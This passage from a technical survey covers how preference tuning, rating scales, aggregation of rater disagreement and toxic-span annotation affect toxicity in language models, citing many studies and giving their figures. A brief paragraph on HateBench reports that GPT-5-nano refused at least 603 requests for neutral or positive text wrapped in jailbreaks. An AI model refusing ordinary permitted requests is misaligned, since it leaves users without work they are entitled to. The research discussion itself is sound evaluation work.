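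InstructGPT made no comparable progress on social bias. The researchers used two sets of paired sentences. In Winogender, a mechanic calls a customer to say that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. In CrowS-Pairs, an especially hard worker is called Carl or Jerome. If p is the probability that a model gives to one sentence when it has to choose between the two, the entropy of its choice is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

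Entropy is 1 when the model finds both sentences equally likely, which counts as unbiased, and approaches 0 as it becomes certain of one.

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender, none | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, be respectful | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, none | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, be respectful | 0.362 | 0.243 |

By this measure, the respectful instruction made InstructGPT more biased than GPT-3. However, entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model prefers. A model that always contradicted the stereotype would score as badly as one that always followed it, so the lower entropy shows that InstructGPT was more certain, but not necessarily that it stereotyped more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because a labeller who ranks responses one prompt at a time has no reason to mark down a story for having a male mechanic.

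### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers of open models often release both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared the two for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 that were severely toxic, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Their detector used a narrow definition of toxicity, abuse that targets a group characteristic such as ethnic origin.

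The researchers then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The table gives the share of responses that the detector counted as toxic.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
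| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Instruction tuning lowered the overall rate of toxic responses in all four models, but not the rate on every topic. Llama-2's toxic responses to the 100 prompts about gender, for example, rose from 7 to 15.

The overall drop in toxicity can't be attributed simply to rankings. Instruction tuning usually combines responses for the model to imitate, comparisons between responses, and examples chosen specifically for safety. Hawkins and colleagues tested only the finished models, so their results don't separate the effects of these components. InstructGPT's results do allow a rough separation, but they give no reason to assume that rankings caused most of the drop.

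Further training also easily undid much of the improvement. The researchers trained the models for a single pass on Dolly, which contains no deliberately toxic text, using a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Toxic output still rose in every model except Llama-2. In two Phi models from Microsoft, it rose from 3.5% to 6.6% and from 3.9% to 6.4%. Gemma-2B became more toxic than its own base model, and its rate on the severely toxic prompts rose from 1.5% to 14.6%.

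The effect of further tuning is hard to predict. Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that users had altered to refuse fewer requests. One altered version of Llama-2 gave toxic responses 10% of the time, but a similar version of Gemma-2-2B did so only 0.8% of the time. Gemma's low toxicity evidently didn't depend on refusing, but these versions lack documentation, so it is difficult to say more.

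### Toxic output in tests from 2026

More recent measurements vary widely, largely because the prompts differ. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose toxicity rate was 4.1% in the 2024 comparison, appears in two papers from January 2026. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a toxicity probability of 62.79% for toxic prompts and 2.58% for non-toxic ones, compared with 98.75% and 20.33% for the base model. The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but for toxic prompts they exceed the maximum scores it reports. They more likely give the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion, which is what "toxicity probability" usually means.

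*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a toxicity rate of 39.5% for the same instruction-tuned model on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Three other instruction-tuned models scored between 33.7% and 38.3%. By contrast, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which OLMo, an open model, responded 100 times to each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Only 0.6% of the responses were toxic, and most prompts never produced one. Toxicity rates are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

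Models differ greatly even when given identical prompts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 1,836 prompts about 34 identity groups. Half asked for hateful text and half for neutral or positive text. Two thirds of the prompts were wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. GPT-5-mini labelled the responses.

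Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful responses, while GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b produced none. GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, refused 1,521 times, and at least 603 of those refusals must have been to requests for neutral or positive text. Refusing may be sensible when a harmless request comes inside a jailbreak, but a count of hateful responses alone would not show how often the model refused.

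GPT-4 produced 312 hateful responses in the original version of this test, and GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 in that version to 455 in this one. But the count for OPT, an older open model that had not changed, rose from 310 to 742, so differences in procedure or labelling must account for part of these changes. The counts of zero are more reliable, because GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels for every response from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b that Becker and colleagues checked.

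None of these tests isolates the effect of comparisons. For that, researchers have to train a model on comparisons alone and examine what changes.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with DPO and GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. As such a model processes text, it keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state x, from which it eventually predicts the next word. In each layer, a block of neurons adds the following to the hidden state:

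m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n, where m_i = f(k_i · x).

Here v_i is a fixed direction that makes some words more likely and others less likely. The neuron's activation, m_i, determines how much of v_i the layer adds. This activation depends on how closely the hidden state matches another fixed direction, k_i. The function f mostly suppresses negative values.

To find toxic neurons, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state, on 561,808 Jigsaw comments with class labels. The probe separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose v_i pointed in the probe's toxic direction and found that many made swearwords and insults more likely.

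The training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2's normal continuation served as the better one, and the researchers produced the worse one by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. No annotator compared the two, so the preferences depend on Jigsaw's class labels and share any gaps in them.

DPO reduced the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208 on a challenge set of 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. The model's weights barely changed, and the toxic neurons' directions were still there. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses these directions rather than removing them, because many tiny changes in earlier layers shift the hidden state so that it activates the toxic neurons less. To support this, they multiplied k_i by ten for seven toxic neurons, which raised the score to 0.458, slightly above the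 original 0.453.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that this explanation was incomplete. They trained four models on the same pairs and tested them on the same challenge prompts. They then used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and leaving the rest unchanged. The resulting drop in toxicity shows how much those neurons contribute. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, so their scores are not comparable with Lee's earlier ones.

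| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from very small shifts throughout the network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, by whether the neuron's vector v_i pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowered activations in neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raised them in those that pointed away.

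Together, the four groups include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of all neurons depending on the model, so they are not specialised circuits. The remaining neurons moved in the toxic direction, and DPO's effect is the net result of these decreases and increases. Patching leaves out the neurons that became more toxic, which is probably why it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models.

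Both studies conclude that the ability to produce toxic text survives training. Yang and colleagues call it "thinly masked" and suggest that small disturbances anywhere in the network could bring it back. This might help explain why fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset made most models more toxic, though nobody has tested that link directly, and those models had learned from much more than DPO pairs.

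### Harmful words or a kind of text

The DPO loss does not tell the model which words made a response worse. It uses the log probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its words:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Suppose in the neighbour example the slur joke, A, loses to the harmless joke, D, and both begin "A man moves in next door". The model gives those opening words the same probability in both jokes, so they cancel out in the loss. From the first difference onwards, training lowers the probability of everything in A, including the slur, the punchline and the full stop. It can single out the slur only if the slur keeps appearing in losing responses while the words around it change. Some later methods score individual words for this reason.

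There is good evidence that DPO picks out harmful words when the pairs allow it. Given the opening "Holy", GPT-2's most likely next word was an expletive. After DPO it was "cow", and the expletive had dropped to fourth place. Yang and colleagues also built a toxic direction from the difference between five rude words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1%, according to whether each neuron pointed along or against that direction. This reproduced most of the drop in toxicity that DPO had produced with 24,576 pairs. The four edited models had toxicity scores between 0.162 and 0.258, compared with 0.191 to 0.245 for DPO. The edited models predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the DPO models, but their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely.

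Other evidence suggests that the model learns something broader than a list of words. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English pairs also reduced toxicity in languages the models hadn't been tuned on, which wouldn't happen if they had learned only to avoid a list of English swearwords. The paper attributes the effect to toxic neurons that several languages share. However, the models may still be avoiding little more than the equivalent swearwords in each language, and the researchers didn't measure how much culture-specific toxicity declined.

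*MetaSteer* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It approximates the effect of DPO as

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + α d,

where h₀(x) is the original model's final hidden state for prompt x, d is a fixed direction and α is the size of the shift. Because the same shift applies to every prompt, it changes the odds of one word against another by the same factor everywhere. A slur would become less likely in an insult, but equally so in a quotation or a history lesson. If the approximation holds, DPO moves the model away from a kind of text, and harmful words are the clearest mark of that kind. The model does not learn when those words do harm.

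The approximation is local and may not extend to larger models or more varied data. InstructGPT didn't behave as if a fixed shift had moved it away from toxicity, since its output became more or less toxic depending on the instruction. Both its training algorithm and its comparisons differed from those in the DPO experiments. Labellers had ranked responses to many kinds of request, and they usually preferred the ones that did what the user wanted. In the DPO experiments, the one consistent difference the researchers built into the pairs was toxicity as defined by the Jigsaw probe.

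What a model learns from comparisons therefore depends heavily on which responses annotators see side by side. Pairs of A and D can teach it to avoid slurs, but they do little to teach it to avoid B, the polite stereotype, because B shares almost none of A's vocabulary. Teaching that would require many pairs in which annotators prefer a harmless joke to a polite stereotype, preferably with similar wording so that the stereotype is almost the only difference.

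## Rating scales and disagreement between raters

A comparison can show that annotators find a polite stereotype less bad than a slur, but not whether they find either acceptable. A rating gives each response its own score on a fixed scale. For example, annotators might rate how far they agree that a response is toxic, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". For the neighbour request, one annotator might give the harmless joke (D) a 1, the lecture (C) a 2, the polite stereotype (B) a 3 and the slur (A) a 4. Even if the chatbot had produced only A and B, these ratings would show that the annotator found A toxic and was unsure about B.

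Ratings therefore supply the level that comparisons lack, but that level is only useful if all annotators use the numbers in roughly the same way. Suppose a second annotator finds each joke exactly as bad as the first does, but saves 4 and 5 for threats. The second annotator would give A a 3, the score the first gave B. In a comparison, both would prefer B to A, so their different uses of the scale wouldn't matter.

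### How people use a scale

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, describe this problem with a simple model. In essence, rater j gives item i a score of at least k if

R_ij > t_jk,

where R_ij is how severe the item seems to that rater and t_jk is the rater's personal threshold for the score k. A low score can mean that the rater sees little harm (a low R) or that the rater is sparing with high scores (a high t). The score alone can't show which.

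The researchers applied this idea to an existing set of safety ratings for AI-generated images and their prompts. Members of the public had scored each item from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts had labeled it safe or unsafe using detailed rules. If a group of raters uses the scale consistently, the share of items that experts labeled unsafe should rise with each higher score. Among East Asian raters, that share did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Latinx and East Asian subgroups did worst on this measure, though they separated items of very different severity about as well as other raters.

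Across all the public raters, scores tracked the experts' verdicts less closely for bias than for sexual or violent content. This suggests that ratings are least dependable for texts like B. However, the experts' rules are the standard, so a group with a different idea of harm would appear to use the scale badly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate different views of harm from poor use of the scale, and results for images may not carry over to text.

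### From ratings to a trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces how ratings affect the models trained on them. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on five-point scales. The 1,761 prompt-response pairs all concerned gender. An "uncensored" model, without safety filtering, wrote the responses, sometimes with an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers excluded about a quarter of their initial recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving suspiciously uniform answers.

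Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and in 85.3% of cases they did not all give the same rating. That figure overstates the disagreement because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. Three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time, so Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is more informative. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups that the researchers examined, which is weak agreement but well above chance. Raters also saw good and bad qualities in the same text. Of the responses they found emotionally aware, they called 20.8% toxic and 33.5% stereotyped.

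The researchers turned the ratings into pairs of better- and worse-rated responses and used DPO to train seven uncensored models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its judgements 85% of the time. The researchers report how much this score changed from before training to after, pooled across all seven models.

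DPO's loss registers only which response won, so a 1 against a 4 counts the same as a 1 against a 2. Ali and colleagues also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that takes ratings as rewards. For toxicity, "strongly disagree" earned a reward of 1.0, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt:

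r̃_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so two toxic responses with rewards of 0 and 0.2 get −1 and 1, and so do two harmless responses with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0. Subtracting the mean removes the absolute level of the rewards, so GRPO, like a comparison, has no zero point. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, with datasets of the same size, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Since neither method uses the absolute level, the study mostly tests ratings as a source of comparisons.

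### Five points, three or two

To study scale length, Ali and colleagues made three versions of the toxicity ratings and trained on each. The table's last column shows how many pairs with a clear winner each scale would give from the four ratings in the neighbour example.

| Scale | Change in toxicity | Pairs from ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 | 6 |
| Three points | −0.225 | 5 |
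| Two points | −0.198 | 2 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. However, all raters used the five-point scale, and the researchers created the shorter scales afterwards by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". For the two-point version, they also dropped every neutral answer. People offered only two options might have answered differently, since anyone inclined to say "neutral" would have had to choose a side. The researchers recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

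The pair counts suggest a reason for the result. On a five-point scale, all four responses have different ratings, which gives six pairs. On a three-point scale, D and C tie, which leaves five. On a two-point scale, B, the polite stereotype and the hardest case of the four, drops out of the training data because its rating was neutral, and the only pairs left are D over A and C over A.

Because DPO ignores the distance between ratings, a longer scale can help it only by supplying more pairs or different ones. Ali and colleagues do not report keeping the number of pairs equal across the three scales, so the benefit may come from more pairs rather than finer distinctions. The source of the benefit hardly matters to a developer who is about to collect ratings, because a five-point question probably takes little more effort to answer. It matters more to someone who already has yes-or-no labels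 and might get the same benefit by labelling more responses.

The advantage of five points over three is also doubtful. The gap is 0.017, compared with 0.044 between five points and two, yet the paper reports p-values of about 0.014 for both and calls only the smaller gap marginal. One of the p-values is probably a misprint.

### Combining several people's ratings

The same study compared five aggregation rules. Suppose three people rate B, the polite stereotype, and answer 2, 4 and 4, in that order. The rules would turn those answers into different labels:

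| Rule | Label for B | Toxicity labels left in the dataset | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 4 and 4 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | 2 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | None | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. However, keeping every rating also leaves three times as many labels as a majority vote and about 20 times as many as full consensus. These label counts follow from the size of the dataset, and the count for full consensus assumes that raters were unanimous about toxicity as often as about the other qualities. Ali and colleagues note that consensus leaves fewer examples, but they don't report matching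 the amount of data here, as they did when comparing demographic groups and when comparing DPO with GRPO. The shortage of data could entirely explain the poor result for consensus.

Comparing averaging with majority voting is a fairer test, because both rules leave one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, and nearly matched keeping every rating while using a third as many labels. This is the study's best evidence that dissenting ratings are worth keeping. However, the two rules may have produced different numbers of training pairs, since two responses with the same label produce no pair.

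The majority vote was also unusually weak. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and the researchers then chose one of the tied ratings at random. Three people who answered at random would give three different ratings 48% of the time. This random tie-breaking could explain why the vote did little better than one rater alone. Developers more often take a vote on a yes-or-no question, where three raters can't tie, but the researchers didn't test that.

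Some of the reduction in toxicity may not depend on toxicity ratings. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, as much as models trained on one toxicity rating per response. Perhaps they learned a generally kinder style. GPT-4o-mini also applied a single definition of toxicity to every model, so a lower score does not show that a model better reflects the people whom a majority vote would have overruled.

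There are also more efficient ways to use graded answers than averaging them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers. One method averaged the answers and nudged the result towards the usual distribution. The other used a small neural network that could learn each person's habits, such as a tendency to give harsh scores.

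With 11-point answers, the network needed 54% fewer people than averaging to reach the same accuracy. When the researchers grouped the answers into five points, it needed 44% fewer, or about 10 people instead of 18. With two points, it needed about 17 instead of 18. A two-point answer doesn't show how harsh someone is, so the network has little to correct. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that developers often collect graded preferences but reduce them to a winner and a loser, or a tie, before training a reward model. This can discard much of the information that a longer scale records.

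The network needs extra answers to learn from, which offsets some of the saving. In a worked example closer to the training of a language model, the researchers estimate that the number of scores needed for 10,000 items with 20 raters each would fall by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000. They didn't train a language model, and their data covered attitudes to family politics, not toxicity. The network also relied on the same people answering every question. Ali's raters judged only five responses each, which is too few to learn much about anyone's habits.

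### Differences between groups of raters

Ali and colleagues found that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a harsher toxicity rating (an odds ratio of 0.82). They report this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but the ratio compares odds, not the ratings themselves. If 30% of women called a response toxic, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.82 gives 0.35, which corresponds to about 26% of men, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated the ratio after reducing the ratings to "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", so it leaves out differences in how strongly people felt.

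Of gender, country, age, politics and ethnicity, only gender had a statistically significant effect on toxicity ratings. However, Black participants rated responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did. Raters within each group also disagreed widely, with an alpha of 0.38 among men and the same among women.

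The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In these comparisons, training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other. The differences between rater groups were smaller than most of the differences between aggregation rules.

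These results don't show that one group's ratings are better. Black and conservative participants found the original responses more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. One explanation is that these participants value different qualities in a response from those GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect. Testing this would require asking members of each group to judge the models trained on their own group's ratings.

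In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) studied raters who belong to the groups that comments discuss. They chose 25,500 news comments, selecting two thirds of them for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each of three pools of raters in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool who were neither.

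Average differences between the pools were very small. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and didn't differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The differences were larger for threats. The control pool was less likely than either of the other pools to rate a comment as a threat, with odds ratios of 0.820 and 0.714.

The averages hide differences on particular comments. For about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity score differed from a specialised pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Chance would produce some of them, because each mean came from only five raters. Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. The 71% is only slightly above the average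 for the whole sample, because two thirds of the sample had been chosen for mentioning one of the groups.

Raters still split sharply on some individual comments. One comment called homosexuality and transgender identity deviations from normal human behaviour. All the LGBTQ raters found it toxic and none of the control raters did. Like response B, the comment demeans a group without using a slur. Another comment sarcastically rewrote "love your neighbour" to exclude gay people. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did, presumably because they recognised it as an attack on prejudice. The researchers picked these examples from the comments with the widest gaps, so they don't show how common such splits are.

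Goyal and colleagues also trained a detector on each pool's labels. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, a set of news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

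Labels from the specialised LGBTQ pool improved detection on HateCheck but worsened it on news comments, while labels from the specialised African American pool did the opposite. Neither test set was labelled by a specialised pool, so a detector that reproduces its raters' minority view of a comment may be scored as wrong.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that differences between people can also stay hidden because the responses developers ask them to choose between are often too alike to reveal how their values vary. It proposes generating deliberately varied responses, which its researchers used to collect 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. If every joke about the neighbours were as mild as D, annotators who disagree sharply about stereotypes would appear to agree.

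### Disagreement as information and as error

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise in ratings, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, from signal worth keeping, which comes from real differences in experience and belief. The expected amount of each depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so a different count is an error. Agreement on what a blurry picture shows depends mostly on clear guidelines, though some pictures are truly ambiguous. Raters draw on their own backgrounds when they identify sexist language, so Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement on that task.

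Toxicity labelling mixes these tasks. Whether A contains a slur is close to a factual question, so an annotator who says it doesn't has probably misread it or doesn't know the word. Whether B is toxic is a matter of judgement, but even on such questions some disagreements come from careless answers, and others disappear once annotators see the rest of the conversation. Annotators can also be inconsistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators contradicted their own earlier answers on 12% of items.

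Three raters are too few to show whether their disagreement is information or error. If half of all people find a response unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time. If 90% of people find a response safe, at least one of three raters will call it unsafe 27% of the time. A two-to-one split could therefore come from either kind of response.

For this reason, *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced conversations with far more ratings. *SimBench* (2025) describes the larger part of DICES, in which 173 raters from the United States and India, balanced by gender and country, judged 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each question about a conversation has about 72 answers. Raters said whether the chatbot's last response was unsafe, with "unsure" as a third option. In one conversation, a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that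 they don't have to talk to it, which some people might find considerate and others rude.

With 72 raters, the margin of error for an even split is about 12 percentage points, compared with 57 for three raters, so a split of 36 to 36 is very unlikely to come from a few people's mistakes. Researchers can also check whether the two sides differ by country, age, gender or education. A difference is good evidence that the disagreement is signal, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it is noise, since people in the same group often disagree too. Most developers couldn't afford 72 ratings for every training example, but they could collect that many for a sample and use it to find the kinds of text that need more than three raters.

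### The case for a majority vote or a fixed policy

A majority vote works well when there is a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. If each rater mislabels 10% of texts, a vote among three is wrong only 2.8% of the time, whereas 10% of the labels are wrong in a dataset that keeps every rating. Voting also limits the damage one careless or malicious rater can do. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of their recruits, which suggests that careless answers are common, and a project with weaker checks could gain more from a vote.

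Voting does much worse when the people with the relevant knowledge are a minority. African Americans made up 13.4% of the US population in the figures that Goyal and colleagues used. They would hold a majority on about one in twenty randomly chosen panels of three raters. More raters per text wouldn't help, because a larger random panel is even less likely to have an African American majority. Hiring raters from the group that a text discusses would help, provided developers know in advance which group that is.

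A fixed policy, like the detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested, avoids the vote by deciding disputed cases beforehand. This is practical because a chatbot has to respond to the neighbour request in some way. It also makes errors easier to identify, since a label either follows the rule or doesn't. However, rules don't remove all disagreement. In the data that Mishra and colleagues studied, an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same verdict on an item, compared with the 3.44 expected if all five had tossed coins.

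A policy can also lead raters to agree on the wrong label. Kraus and Kroll recount that researchers who wanted consistent labels for violence on television defined it so rigidly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

Researchers can preserve disagreement in the data and still make a single decision later. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot. The filters agreed barely more than chance on 7,795 questions, many of them controversial. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people resembling the chatbot's users whether 50 of the disputed questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement among the participants was low (alpha = 0.21), but the average rating for most questions leaned towards "yes", so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

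Developers can keep that choice open by storing every rating, along with whatever raters agree to disclose about themselves. They can later calculate a majority vote, an average or one group's view from the individual ratings, but they can't recover the ratings from the result. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on the share of raters who called a comment toxic. A comment that three of five raters call toxic gets 0.6, and one that all five call toxic gets 1. The developer can then decide how much objection is enough to block a response.

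## Marking harmful spans: agreement and use in detectors

Comparisons and ratings apply to a whole response, so they don't show which words are harmful. Annotators can record this by marking spans, which are stretches of text stored as start and end positions, often with a category such as "insult" or "threat". If the slur in response A runs from the 40th character to the 45th, the annotator records those two numbers and perhaps the category "identity attack". A detector trained on spans can highlight the harmful words for a human moderator, which saves time on long comments. Developers can also use spans to reward or edit parts of a chatbot's response.

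Annotators mark different words depending on the question they are asked. In some studies they mark the words that are toxic, and in others they mark the words that led them to a label, which are called a rationale. The two can differ completely. In "Moving house was a bloody nightmare", an annotator looking for swearwords marks "bloody", although the sentence attacks nobody and gives no reason to call it toxic. The same annotator marks nothing in response B, the joke that people from a certain country never pay their share, but someone justifying a toxic label for B would probably mark "never pay their share".

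Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024), in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, asked annotators to mark toxic words, which they defined as swearwords, slurs and other profanity. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), which covers tasks such as judging sentiment, asked annotators to choose a label and then mark the words that supported it. It points out that most rationale datasets give annotators a label and ask them to justify it, which leaves no room for annotators to disagree.

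### Scoring overlap

Suppose two annotators read the comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." One marks "trash" and the other marks "despicable piece of trash". The usual measure of overlap is

F1 = 2 × (amount both marked) / (amount the first marked + amount the second marked),

where researchers count either characters or words. Some use simpler rules, and the choice matters a great deal:

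| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The spans differ | 0 |
| Character F1 | 2 × 5 / (5 + 25) | 0.33 |
| Word F1 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.40 |
| Any overlap | The spans share a word | 1 |

These annotators agree that the comment is insulting and that "trash" is part of the insult, yet their score could be anything from 0 to 1. Raw agreement, by contrast, overstates how much annotators agree, because they all leave most words unmarked. Barbarestani's crowdworkers gave the same answer for 98% of words, but their kappa was 0.76.

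### How well annotators agree

The best-known span dataset comes from a 2021 competition, which Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They took news comments that a majority of earlier raters had called toxic and asked new raters which parts made them toxic. HateXplain, also from 2021, contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified their choice. HateBRXplain applies a similar scheme to Brazilian Instagram comments. *MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) introduces URTOX, the first Urdu dataset with manually marked toxic spans.

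| Dataset | Size | What annotators marked | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2021 | 10,629 comments | Parts responsible for an earlier toxic label | Kappa 0.61 on 35 posts, above 0.55 on larger samples |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | Words that justify their own label | Alpha 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 comments | Words that justify an offensive label | Alpha 0.62 |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | 498 Reddit threads | Swearwords, slurs and other profanity | Kappa 0.76 |
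| URTOX | 14,342 texts | Toxic words and phrases | Kappa 0.82 |

These figures use different units and measures, so small differences mean little. But agreement is highest in the last two rows, where the task is mostly to find explicit insults, and lowest for HateXplain, whose annotators had to explain a judgement. The student annotators of *Something Just Like TRuST* reached an alpha of 0.55 on spans, almost the same as their 0.56 on toxicity, although only three of the original six were still available for the span task.

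Barbarestani and colleagues tested how the question affects annotation by marking the same 209 comments themselves. Two marked every swearword, while the third considered whether the words were meant to offend somebody. Kappa was 0.81 between the first two but 0.59 and 0.57 between each of them and the third. The third annotator's spans overlapped with the others' 77% of the time but matched them exactly only about 45%. So the annotators mostly found the same places but disagreed about where the harm began and ended. Where two of them marked just a swearword, the third also marked the noun it described.

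Such disagreements don't appear in the SemEval data because the researchers assigned up to seven raters to each comment and kept only the characters that a majority had marked. Most of the resulting spans are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), by one of the competing teams, gives an average span length of 2.29 words and notes that some spans cover harmless words or miss toxic ones. The best system in the competition reached a character F1 of 70.83 out of 100. A simple list of words that were common inside the training spans and rare outside them scored 64.98. Much of the competition therefore tested whether systems could recognise familiar insults.

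*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that 6.1% of toxic comments in the training set and 19.7% in the test set have no marked span. On these comments, the competition gave a system a full score if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything. A system that never marked anything would therefore have scored 19.7 on the test set, more than the 12.22 that random marking achieved.

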